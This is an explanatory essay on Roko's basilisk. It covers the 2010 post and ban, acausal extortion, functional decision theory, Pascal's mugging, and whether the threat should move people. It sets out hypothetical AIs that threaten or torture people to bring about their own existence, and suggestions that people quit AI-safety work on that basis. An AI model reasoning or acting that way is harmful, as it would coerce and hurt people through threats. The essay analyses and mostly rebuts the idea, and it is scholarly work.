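# Whether fear of a punishing future AI moves people to act, and whether the idea is an information hazard

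## The 2010 argument and the ban on discussing it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a powerful future artificial intelligence (AI) that might punish people who knew it could exist and did not help to create it. A user called Roko posted it on 23 July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky soon deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years. The idea came to be named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because on Roko's reasoning, merely learning of the idea exposed a person to the punishment.

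People have argued ever since about whether a threat from a machine that does not exist can, or should, change what anybody does. They have also argued about whether the idea harms the people who hear it, in which case it might be better not to pass it on. Both disputes depend on the post's central claim, the basilisk argument, which holds that a future AI would have reason to punish people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. Retellings often garble that claim, so it helps to start with what Roko wrote.

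### The post and its setting

Many LessWrong users in 2010 followed the work of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People there thought an AI might improve itself until it far surpassed human intelligence, an event they called the singularity. They feared that such an AI would destroy humanity unless its makers chose its goals with great care, and they hoped to build a "Friendly AI" that would preserve what humans value. Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV) as its goal, meaning roughly that the AI would pursue what humanity would want on reflection, with room for moral progress.

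The institute depended on donations. The day before the basilisk post, Roko argued in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* that giving heavily to an efficient charity makes the giver's own life worse. He reasoned that the few people close to the giver lose money and time, notice, and retaliate, while the billions of strangers who each benefit slightly do nothing in return. He said that his own family and friends had pressured him, and that the partner of someone important in the movement wanted that person to do less. He wrote that markets pay people for being useful to others, but charity has no similar way to reward the giver.

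The next day's post, *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*, offered a strange way out. It relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A donor who buys a lottery ticket will therefore win in some branch. If the donor has firmly committed to giving all the winnings to AI research, the version who wins donates a large sum, and the versions who lose have done their part for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

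The basilisk was one passage in that scheme, and both LessWrong's wiki and the site's critics have preserved it. Roko raised the possibility that, if the singularity went well, the AI in charge "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but had not given all their spare money to reducing them. (Existential risks are risks of human extinction or comparably permanent ruin.) The world would then be one of plenty for people who had ignored the problem, but a living hell for many of those who had worked on it, perhaps the less generous half. Roko granted that this was unjust, but called it an "oh-so-very utilitarian" injustice, meaning one that a calculation of total welfare might recommend.

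He did not lay the reasoning out in steps, but it comes to this:

1. A very powerful AI will one day exist.
2. That AI would prefer to have existed sooner.
3. It will be able to infer who knew, beforehand, that it might exist.
4. People who foresee that it will punish them for not helping will help.
5. So it has reason to punish those who knew and did not help.

Roko stated the first premise only as an "if". The second follows from the AI's good intentions. *Roko's basilisk*, the long and hostile article on the website RationalWiki, explains that more than 150,000 people die every day and a benevolent AI could save many of them, so each day of delay means many deaths it could have prevented. A machine indifferent to human deaths would lack this motive for hastening its own creation.

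The third premise is easy to grant for a donor who is still alive when the AI arrives and has left bank records and forum comments. For somebody long dead, the AI would have to build a simulation of the person and punish that, and according to the RationalWiki article, the necessary information would no longer exist. The threat of punishing a simulation would also work only on people who regard a simulated copy as themselves, a view the article attributes to Yudkowsky and to many of those whom the idea upset. The article's claim that the whole argument becomes meaningless without that view is too strong, since a reader in 2010 could reasonably expect to live for a few more decades.

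Rob Bensinger's 2015 account of the affair and LessWrong's wiki page on the subject both say that Roko offered the scenario as a reason against building such an AI, though many retellings have him urging people to fund the AI or suffer. If an AI that followed humanity's extrapolated wishes would torture its own supporters, then something was wrong with the plan to build one. Roko's reply to a comment under the post supports this reading. The commenter had objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than to bring it money. Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob, and that the institute should replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives" on people who work against existential risk. But the post also advised donors, through the lottery scheme, on how to stay safe if the plan went ahead.

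The idea was not wholly Roko's, either. The RationalWiki article traces the phrase "acausal blackmail" to a March 2010 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, which drew on a talk Yudkowsky gave at a decision theory workshop. It adds that people at the institute were already discussing something like the basilisk by July.

### How a later agent could seem to influence an earlier one

There is a gap between the fourth premise and the conclusion. By the time the AI exists, people have either donated or not. Punishing those who didn't would use up resources and could not make the AI exist any sooner, so the AI has no obvious reason to do it.

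People often act now because of what they predict someone else will do later. A tenant cleans the flat before an inspection because the tenant can predict what the landlord will do on finding it dirty. Nothing has to travel back in time, because the prediction comes before the cleaning. But the landlord has reasons to follow through, since he will be there next year and has a reputation to keep up with other tenants. Roko's AI gets nothing further from its donors once it exists, so a donor who predicts it correctly might well expect it to leave everyone alone. To explain why the AI would punish anyone, Roko drew on a branch of decision theory that gives predictions much more weight.

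The standard introductory example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. A being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly sets two boxes before a player. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. Before the player chooses, the predictor puts $1 million in the opaque box if it expects the player to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the player to take both.

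The argument for taking both boxes is that the million is either there or it isn't, and either way two boxes hold $1,000 more than one. This follows from causal decision theory, in which the value of a choice depends only on what the choice causes. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so tend to leave rich. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, they average $990,000, while those who take both average $11,000. Taking one box has the higher average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

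One suggestion for how a choice made now could bear on a box filled yesterday is that the predictor simulates the player. The player and the simulation then reason the same way and reach the same answer. Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, concedes that it is mysterious how a person's free will could influence the simulation's output, but finds it no more mysterious than how free will could influence the output of the person's own brain.

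In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the example on LessWrong's wiki page, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way end up with $1 each. But if the players are exact copies, each can predict that the other will make the same move. The only possible results are then $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating looks like the sensible choice even though neither copy can affect the other. Douglas Hofstadter called this idea superrationality, and Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes how some theorists apply it to any opponent who is similar enough. Yudkowsky had been working on timeless decision theory, which was meant to give the same answer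 by having an agent take into account that accurate models of it will decide as it does.

Roko observed that what makes cooperation possible here seems to make threats possible too. LessWrong's page illustrates this with an earlier agent, Alice, and a later one, Bob. Alice knows every line of Bob's program, though nobody has built him yet. Under this program, Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. If she is certain that Bob will one day exist, she seems to have a reason to pay.

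If Bob follows causal decision theory, he will see when his turn comes that Alice has already decided and that punishing her gains him nothing. Alice can read this in his program, so she keeps her money. If he follows something like timeless decision theory, he can take into account that Alice predicted his choice by running a copy of him in her head. She might pay if the copy punishes her for not paying, but she won't if it lets her off. Because Bob later decides as the copy did, he may have a reason to carry out a punishment that does him no good at the time.

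This is acausal extortion, a supposed threat between agents who cannot communicate, which works only because each can reason about what the other would do. That reasoning is demanding for both parties. Alice has Bob's exact program, but a person reading a forum in 2010 had only a few paragraphs of speculation about a machine that nobody knew how to build.

### Why hearing the argument seemed dangerous

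In Roko's argument, knowing about the threat puts a person in danger, whereas knowing about most threats makes people safer. A threat cannot influence somebody who has never thought of it, so an AI that punishes only to influence people has no reason to punish the ignorant. The threat can influence somebody who has thought of it, so by this reasoning readers became possible targets once they understood the post.

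The passage itself describes a slightly different threat, against people who "knew about existential risks" and gave too little, which would have included many LessWrong readers before Roko posted anything. Hearing the argument brought a further danger because, according to LessWrong's page, Roko held that the AI would particularly target people who had thought about it. They had a better chance of simulating the AI in their minds, which put them closer to Alice's position in the example. He also suggested that giving more out of fear might not make a person safe, because the AI would be even more likely to want to punish someone who was thinking that way. Some commenters took this seriously, and the RationalWiki article reports complaints that simply reading the post had raised the odds of punishment.

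All of this rests on the fourth premise, which is a claim about how people behave. The AI gains from the threat only if the threat moves people. Call the share of hearers who help because of it the response rate, *r*. Suppose that each person it moves is worth *b* to the AI, and that punishing each of the others costs it *c*. Then for every person who hears the threat, a policy of punishing is worth

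*r* × *b* − (1 − *r*) × *c*.

If nobody responds, *r* is zero and the policy is a pure loss. If punishing one person uses up a hundredth of the value one helper adds, slightly under 1% of hearers must respond for the AI to break even. Using fewer resources on punishment lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. People who would have helped anyway do not count towards *r*, and anyone the threat turns into an opponent counts against the policy. Whether the AI gains overall therefore depends on how people respond to the threat, which decision theory cannot determine.

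Roko acknowledged that one might doubt whether anybody could take the possibility seriously enough to be motivated by it. He answered with a single case, an unnamed person at the Singularity Institute who had terrible nightmares because of the idea. This is evidence that the idea can frighten someone, but the premise is that frightened people then help, and a person might lose sleep over the idea for weeks without donating any more money.

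### The reply, the deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied in the comments under the post, on 24 July 2010 according to the anthropologist Beth Singler in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. He quoted Roko's remark about the nightmares, then wrote "Listen to me very closely, you idiot" and put his central warning in capital letters. He said a superintelligence could have a motive to carry out such blackmail only if people thought about it in sufficient detail, so they should not do so. He doubted that Roko, or perhaps anyone, knew enough detail for that. He also said he was banning the post.

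According to the RationalWiki article, the post and all the discussion below it were gone within four hours. Yudkowsky left a notice in their place saying that the original had psychologically damaged some readers and that he would ban any further comment on the topic. The deletion looked to many people like proof that he believed the argument. He later denied this and said he had worried about some unknown variant of it.

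Roko left the site and deleted everything else he had written there. He came back briefly a few months later to say he wished he had never come across any of these ideas, or even the link that first led him to them. By then he had in mind a small but not negligible probability, something like 1 in 500.

For a while users referred to the "Forbidden Post". One of them had already compared the idea to the deadly images in "BLIT", a 1988 story by David Langford in which a picture called a basilisk kills those who look at it. In early 2011 another user, cousin_it, coined the name "Roko's basilisk". The ban held on LessWrong, but it helped the story spread elsewhere. By 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* had mentioned the basilisk, the magazine *Slate* had run an article about it, and Yudkowsky was explaining himself at length on Reddit. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published a wiki page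 setting out the argument and the history. Users could now discuss the subject and link to the page, though moderators kept the right to delete particularly low-quality discussions.

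## The case that a person who hears the threat should act on it

A person can think the basilisk argument is almost certainly wrong and still wonder whether to act on it. People often take precautions against unlikely dangers. A homeowner might put the chance of a serious fire this year at 1 in 1,000. If a fire would cost $400,000, the expected loss (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) is $400, so insurance at $300 looks like a good buy.

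The same calculation can make giving in to a future AI look sensible. Years of torture would be far worse than giving up some money or changing jobs. Let *L* be the harm from the torture, *c* now be what the person gives up by helping, and *p* be the chance of an AI that punishes people who didn't help. If helping removes the danger, it is worth doing whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

Suppose a person counts helping as a loss of 1,000 units, on whatever scale they use to weigh outcomes, and the punishment as a loss of 10 billion, which is ten million times as bad. If *p*, the probability of being punished for not helping, is one in a million, the expected loss from not helping is 10,000 units, ten times the loss from helping. To justify refusing, the person would have to put *p* below 1 in 10 million, which takes a lot of confidence about how a machine that nobody has built would behave.

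The argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on Roko having been right. A person can agree that the AI probably wouldn't follow through once it existed and still put *p* above 1 in 10 million. Waiting for better evidence is no use either, because by the time anyone could check whether the AI punishes people, it would be too late to help create it.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

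The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in much this way for believing in God. Hájek and Jackson set out his wager in modern terms in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. A person can wager for God, by believing or by living as though God exists, or can decline to. Wagering for God brings an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome is worth a finite amount. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so wagering for God has the higher expected value however unlikely it is that God exists.

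An infinite reward is more than Pascal's argument needs, and it creates a problem. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so by Pascal's arithmetic the coin toss is as good as wagering outright. So is a plan to wager only if one particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. Hájek and Jackson point out that a large finite reward avoids this problem and can still justify the wager. Only so many people will ever consider the wager, so there is a lowest probability above zero that any of them gives to God's existence, and the reward only has to be large enough to justify wagering at that probability. The basilisk argument doesn't need eternal torture either, only a harm larger than *c* divided by *p*, which is a billion units in the example above.

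Pascal relied on a reward, whereas people who obey Roko's AI gain only their safety. Some commentators read an infinite punishment into the wager as well, but Hájek and Jackson find this hard to reconcile with Pascal's remark that God's justice towards the outcast is less vast than God's mercy towards the elect. Betting on God also does not affect whether God exists, but the AI will exist only if people build it, so there would be nothing to fear if everyone refused to help. The resemblance is still close enough that Singler, in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, treats the affair as an example of implicit religion in a community that hoped to perfect human rationality and derided religious belief.

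Three years before Roko's post, Yudkowsky described a closer parallel to the threat in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill a huge number of people. The number can be written very briefly in a notation for repeated powers, but writing it out in full would take far more material than the known universe contains.

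One way to make Occam's razor precise is to give a claim a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. But a few extra symbols in the mugger's threat can increase the number of victims by a far larger factor than they lower the probability, so a reasoner who multiplies the probability by the number of victims will hand over the money. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he couldn't satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the calculation. He worried about an AI that would act on the calculation without questioning it.

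*Pascal's mugging*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), turns the example into a dialogue. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger payment later. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping an ordinary promise. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the value of what is in the wallet, but Pascal replies that the chance of getting that much is far lower, since the man probably doesn't have the money. So the mugger claims magical powers, which have no such limit. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. At those odds the offer is worth 100 days on average, while the wallet is worth one day, so Pascal hands it over.

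Pascal's doubt about the money applies to the basilisk too. The storyteller can make the punishment as long and painful as they like, but *p* may fall below one in a million as *L* grows, because an AI that would use a few resources to punish someone might not use a thousand times as many.

The first commenters on Yudkowsky's post argued about why the mugger's threat should count for anything. One asked why refusing to pay would make the deaths more likely rather than less. Typing a random string of letters might also cause or prevent a catastrophe in some outside reality, yet people don't stop typing because of that. Another answered that the mugger had said refusing would lead to the deaths, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Others thought that a stranger who opens with an outrageous claim for profit doesn't deserve that trust. Roko's AI doesn't exist,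 so it has made no statement. The threat comes from people speculating on a forum, so even this weak reason for connecting the harm with a refusal is missing.

### An AI on Earth and a mugger's magic

In April 2026 a LessWrong user argued that Roko's threat might work on people after all. The user thought comparing it with Pascal's mugging was a mistake, because many people expect a superintelligent AI on this planet within a few decades, while hardly anyone expects to meet a wizard from outside the universe. The AI could also search the internet for people who had thought about the threat and defied it. The user dropped Roko's assumption that the AI would be benevolent. In this version its goal is to exist in as many possible worlds as it can, and it punishes people to that end.

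The user then considered the usual rebuttals. Torture would waste resources. An AI might not need the kind of decision theory that the threat requires. Rival AIs might interfere with one another, or superintelligences might follow norms against extortion. An AI might discover that torture is objectively wrong. Perhaps no human can model such a mind well enough for the threat to work. The user found a possible answer to each, and observed that people on LessWrong agreed that the threat fails but not on why. The user concluded that someone who had already thought hard about the threat would be rational to speed up AI progress, even if they put the chance at only 0.1%.

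Several rebuttals can together make the threat very unlikely even if none is decisive. If there were eight independent rebuttals, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that all eight fail would be 1 in 256. But that is still thousands of times more than one in a million, and the real figure could be higher because the rebuttals overlap. People who argue for acting on the threat have a point here, because doubtful objections won't bring the expected loss below a modest sacrifice if the harm is large enough.

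The complaint about the comparison with the mugger is reasonable too. The entry on *Pascal's mugging* at the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do as much good as they can, notes that the term covers only cases with very small probabilities, though people sometimes apply it to anything with high stakes. Roko's own figure of about 1 in 500 is hardly that small. But *p* is the chance of a superintelligent AI multiplied by the chance that such an AI would punish people for not helping, and good evidence that superintelligence is coming is not evidence about whom it would punish.

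The cost of helping may also be much larger than the money or effort involved. The user acknowledged that people who give in might contribute to the torture of others and do things that are terrible by their own standards. Anyone who cares about these harms should use a higher *c*.

### Threats that point the other way

All of these sums assume that helping is the safe choice. Some other possible AI might punish the people who helped. Call the chance of that *q*. A person who doesn't help faces an expected loss of *p* × *L*, and a person who helps faces *q* × *L* plus the cost *c*. Helping pays only if

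(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

With *p* at one in a million, *L* at 10 billion and *c* at 1,000, the result depends on *q*:

| Chance of an AI that punishes helpers (*q*) | Expected harm avoided by helping | Net gain from helping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.5 in a million | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.9 in a million | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.95 in a million | 500 | −500 |
| 1.2 in a million | −2,000 | −3,000 |

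Helping is still worthwhile if *q* is half of *p*, but not if it is 95% of *p*. If *q* is 1.2 in a million, helping raises the expected harm, and someone who already works on AI would have reason to give up as much as 2,000 units to quit.

So whether the person should help depends on whether *p* exceeds *q* by more than 1 in 10 million, and nobody has any way to estimate that. Imagining a worse punishment doesn't settle the question. If *L* is a quadrillion units, a difference of just over one in a trillion is enough to justify helping, and the same difference in the other direction is enough to justify giving up 1,000 units to avoid helping.

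Philosophers have long made a similar objection to Pascal, who considered only one god. Yudkowsky's example is a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention Martin's 1983 "perverse master", who might punish people who wager for him and reward those who don't. Hájek and Jackson report Hiller and Hansen's reply to Pascal's mugging, which is that for every mugger who offers a reward for handing over the wallet, there is a possible mugger who offers a similar reward for keeping it.

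Yudkowsky's 2007 post explains why one can't simply assume that the opposite possibilities cancel out. With infinite stakes, one can argue that all the infinities are the same size and call it a draw. But if the stakes are finite and don't balance exactly, whichever side is very slightly more likely decides everything. A person who refuses to help should therefore argue that they can't tell whether *p* or *q* is larger, not that the two are equal.

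### Whether the familiar threat is likelier than its opposite

People who take the threat seriously often think they can tell which possible AI is more likely. An AI that wants to exist seems much more natural than one that wants not to, since existing makes most goals easier to pursue. People are also more likely to respond to the threat they have already heard of, and an AI gains nothing from a threat that nobody responds to. One LessWrong user called the familiar threat a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. The user added that one can't predict a chess program's exact moves but can still predict that it would rather lose a pawn than a queen.

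Jeff Jordan defended Pascal's wager in a similar way, arguing from tradition that gods people have actually worshipped deserve more credence than gods a philosopher has made up. Pasternack examines this defence in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*. The basilisk has little tradition behind it, since it goes back to one blog post in 2010.

The opposite threat, that an AI will punish people who helped build one, could also come from an AI that wants to exist. The same years of research might produce several different AIs, and helping one of them makes its rivals less likely. A rival that wants to exist has the same motive as Roko's AI, and would punish people who helped the competition. An AI with humane goals might penalise people who gave in to extortion, so that extortion stops working. These AIs are no stranger than Roko's. Which AI people on a forum have heard of also has very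 little to do with which one somebody eventually builds. The chess comparison is weak because people know the rules of chess and have watched millions of games, but have no such experience with superintelligent machines.

The user replied that the AIs might cooperate, since nearly all of them would want to exist and few would mind hurting people to make that happen. Another user saw no reason to expect an alliance, because AIs that don't share human values don't necessarily share one another's, and may be as different from each other as they are from people.

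Even people who accept the familiar threat disagree about what it demands. Roko's AI would want donations towards reducing existential risks, while the AI in the 2026 version wants people to speed up its creation. The user suggested that those who couldn't do so directly might resign from jobs in AI safety or undermine people who warn of the danger. A donor who obeyed Roko's AI could be funding the work that the other AI wants stopped, in which case one reader's *p* is part of another reader's *q*.

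The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes also describe Jordan's "ecumenical" reply to the problem of many gods. Someone who can't tell which god is real might still do better to pick one than to pick none. By the same reasoning, a person who hears the threat should help some possible AI rather than none. But this works only if doing nothing has the worst odds, which isn't the case if enough of the possible AIs punish people for helping the wrong one.

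### Whether to ignore very small probabilities

A person could also refuse to calculate the expected value. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake, because those who always follow the expected value will, in some cases, very probably end up poor and "on death's door" for no good reason. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this idea in 1714 to deal with the St Petersburg paradox, a game with an infinite expected payout that most people would pay very little to play.

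Part of Monton's case is that people only live once. Choosing the higher expected value tends to turn out well over a long series of similar gambles because the wins and losses average out. One life doesn't contain enough one-in-a-million gambles for that to happen.

The right cut-off is hard to determine. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* gives several proposals. Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768, and Monton 1 in 2 quadrillion. Bostrom's mugger, at 1 in 10 quadrillion, falls below all of these. A basilisk at one in a million falls below Buffon's and Condorcet's cut-offs but is 2 billion times too likely for Monton's. Roko's 1 in 500 and the 0.1% in the 2026 post are above all three, so someone who believes those figures can't use these cut-offs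 to dismiss the threat as too unlikely. The answer also depends on how finely a person divides the possibilities, since the chance that some AI will punish them may be above the cut-off while the chance for each particular kind of AI is below it.

Some philosophers prefer to ignore possibilities that are far-fetched, rather than those that are merely unlikely. Hájek and Jackson give an example from Kaczmarek, in which a warlord will release a medicine that could save millions of lives if she gets the narrator's wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Snow there is extremely unlikely, but handing over the wallet seems more reasonable than paying a wizard. The LessWrong users were arguing about whether Roko's AI is more like the snow or the wizard.

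Another approach keeps the sum but limits how much any outcome can count, so that utility is bounded. If no harm counts for more than a billion units, a one-in-a-million chance can't justify giving up 1,000 units, even when *q* is zero. The drawback is that once a punishment is near the limit, making it a thousand times longer hardly matters. The limit also does little for someone who shares Roko's estimate of 1 in 500. At that probability, any harm above 500,000 units justifies giving up 1,000, so a limit that blocked the argument would mean that no torture could be more than 500 times as bad as what the person gives up by helping.

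Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that refusing to act on tiny probabilities leads to worse problems than acting on them. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. It seems better still to multiply the probability by 0.999999 again in exchange for another vast increase in the number of lives. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anybody is below one in a million. Yet if every step was an improvement, the final gamble must be better than saving one life for certain. To avoid this conclusion, a person can say that at some step no increase in the number of lives, however vast, makes up for a tiny drop in probability.

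Wilkinson concedes that some people will accept that, but argues that they will also have to let irrelevant facts, such as what happened in ancient Egypt, affect their choices. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory has one of three problems. It is reckless and favors tiny chances of enormous payoffs, it is timid and rejects excellent trades to avoid small extra risks, or it allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. They also define recklessness and timidity for bad payoffs, so the difficulty applies to threats as well as offers.

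Wilkinson's defence is of limited use to someone worried about Roko's AI, because it concerns moral choices. Many people around the world make many moral gambles, and some of them will pay off. For choices about a person's own life, Wilkinson grants that Monton's argument looks like a good reason not to act on tiny probabilities, and the fear of being punished is about a person's own life. Even people who always act on tiny probabilities would need to know which action those probabilities favour.

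The research organisation Rethink Priorities, in *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, gives a reason for ignoring very small probabilities that fits the basilisk better than a fixed cut-off. Evidence is usually too coarse to support definite probabilities for very unlikely outcomes, and this can be a good reason to round them down to zero. Hájek and Jackson discuss a related objection to Pascal's wager, that someone with little evidence might have only a range of probabilities for God's existence, and if the range includes zero, the wager fails. Pascal's defenders can answer that it is dogmatic to allow zero for something that might be true. That answer doesn't rescue the basilisk argument, which depends on *p* − *q*, because a person can think both kinds of AI possible without knowing whether the difference is above or below zero. If it could lie anywhere between minus one and plus one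 in a million, helping might prevent 10,000 units of expected harm or add 10,000, and the person loses 1,000 units by helping either way.

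## The case that the threat gives nobody a reason to act

The insurance argument starts from *p*, the chance that a future AI would punish people for not helping. Many people who reject the basilisk argument argue that the AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone. If they are right, *p* is far smaller than the chance of a dangerous superintelligence.

### Punishing people after the fact

The simplest objection is that an AI that follows causal decision theory would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment, because people would already have helped or not. Commenters on LessWrong raised this objection in 2010, and Yudkowsky restated it on Reddit in 2014. LessWrong's page *Roko's basilisk* reproduces the Reddit passage.

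Yudkowsky didn't think this objection settled the matter. Many theorists deny that rational players must defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and he pointed out that most of their arguments also count against the objection. One such argument comes from functional decision theory (FDT), a successor to his timeless decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent that treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best results, wherever that function is computed. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. Likewise, an accurate prediction of a choice has to match the choice, so an agent following FDT doesn't imagine choosing differently while the prediction stays the same.

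This leads to odd behaviour in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The player can see a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other, and could take both. An agent following FDT takes only the million, because the predictor would have left that box empty for an agent disposed to take both.

Roko's AI would be in much the same position. It can see that it exists, as the player can see the million, and punishing people would use resources and gain it nothing. But if people had helped create it because they correctly predicted that it would punish those who didn't, an AI disposed not to punish might have arrived later or not at all. An AI that follows FDT could carry out the policy it would have wanted people to predict, even after that prediction had led them to help.

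In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal that rejected it, uses a very similar case to argue for rejecting functional decision theory (FDT). In his example, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. So FDT recommends that he have children, although he already exists and nothing he does now could change that. An AI that punishes people to secure an existence it already has reasons the same way.

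Even an AI that accepts FDT might not punish anyone. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) points out that a predictor can often tell what people will do without running anything like their decision procedure. It might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. MacAskill argues that, on the most natural reading of FDT, the agent should treat such a prediction as a mere statistical correlation and choose as causal decision theory would. People who fear Roko's AI have guessed at its behaviour from a few paragraphs on a forum. If such a guess doesn't count as running the AI's decision procedure, an AI that follows FDT has no more reason to punish them than one that follows causal decision theory.

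Defenders of the threat would have to say how closely a person's reasoning must resemble the AI's, and nobody has worked that out. *Stop Doing Decision Theory Without Metaphysics*, a post on LessWrong, calls this one of FDT's unsolved problems and argues that, without a solution, agents following the theory can reliably cooperate only with agents whose source code is identical to their own. MacAskill doubts that the question has a factual answer. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign when an ordinary one would not, and omits it when an ordinary one would show it. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what people in that country mean by the sign.

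A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory Not Even Wrong Also Wrong*, a 2026 critique, answered that the two calculators do run the same algorithm, because knowing one's output helps predict the other's. That test is sensible, but the basilisk argument does poorly on it, because a superintelligence deciding whether to torture people would learn almost nothing about its own decision from what a nervous reader had concluded years before.

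FDT also has a difficulty in its foundations, because an agent comparing its options has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give. Schwarz objects that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that Newcomb's opaque box holds a round square. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks philosophers can solve this problem, and adds that it seldom arises for people. They don't know which procedure their minds follow, so they can instead suppose that they follow a different one, which is possible. The AI deciding whether to punish may not be able to do this if it can read its own source code.

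Few academics have taken up the theory, even though Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented it in a leading philosophy journal, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. According to *Not Even Wrong*, no academic decision theorists accept it, not even Levinstein. Another commenter replied that many accomplished philosophers now work at AI companies and other research organisations, and that a good share of them accept some form of it.

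This disagreement is about what is rational to do, which doesn't settle what a future AI would do. Schwarz separates the two questions when he asks which decision rule an engineer should give an agent so that it does well over its lifetime. He allows that a purely selfish agent might do better with FDT. Programmers could build an AI that follows a theory philosophers reject, or an AI could adopt such a theory itself.

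An AI that starts out with causal decision theory could see that it would profit from being the sort of agent that keeps its promises and carries out its threats, and change itself accordingly. A LessWrong user called Tailcalled argued that this wouldn't restore the basilisk's threat, because the change would pay off only in dealings that begin after the AI makes it, and people who read a blog post in 2010 formed their predictions long before. The user who defended the threat in *Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans* in April 2026 replied that an AI could also care about how many possible worlds contain it, which its reasoning can affect without any signal travelling back in time. But an AI that still judged acts by what they cause would have no reason to start caring about effects of that kind, so somebody would have to build it to care about them from the beginning.

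### Why bluffing is cheaper

Even if somebody built an AI willing to honour such policies, the AI would do best if people believed the threat but it never carried out the punishment.

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people hear the threat. The AI gains 50 units for each person who complies because of it and loses 1 unit for each of the others it punishes. If 1% comply, the AI gains 500 units but loses 990. If 5% comply, it gains 2,500 and loses 950, for a net gain of 1,550. It breaks even when just under 2% comply.

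At a 5% response rate, punishing people therefore looks worthwhile, but only compared with making no threat. If the same fifty people would have complied with an empty threat, the AI can skip the punishments and keep the whole 2,500 units. Carrying out the threat is worthwhile only if it brings in helpers whom a bluff would not. They would have to be able to tell whether the AI would punish people, and refuse to help if it wouldn't. Each is worth 50 units, so it takes 19 of them to offset the punishment of 950 people and a twentieth to produce a net gain.

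| Response rate | People who comply | Net result if the AI punishes the rest | Net result if it bluffs and nobody can tell | Compliers who must be able to spot a bluff before punishing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | −490 | 500 | 20, more than comply |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 5% | 50 | 1,550 | 2,500 | 20 |
| 10% | 100 | 4,100 | 5,000 | 19 |

A higher response rate makes the threat more profitable but hardly changes the last column. With these costs, about 20 people in every 1,000 must be able to spot a bluff, however many others the threat frightens into helping.

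Reducing what the AI loses by punishing people does change this. If it loses only a hundredth of a unit per person punished, one person who can spot a bluff is enough. *Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans* suggests that an AI might reduce its loss by deciding to punish people only in the small fraction of possible worlds that have some rare, randomly distributed property. A person who weighs expected losses would have to multiply *p* by that fraction, though a terrible enough punishment might still frighten them. But the AI loses nothing by bluffing in any world, so if nobody can spot a bluff, bluffing is still the better choice for it, however little it would lose by punishing people.

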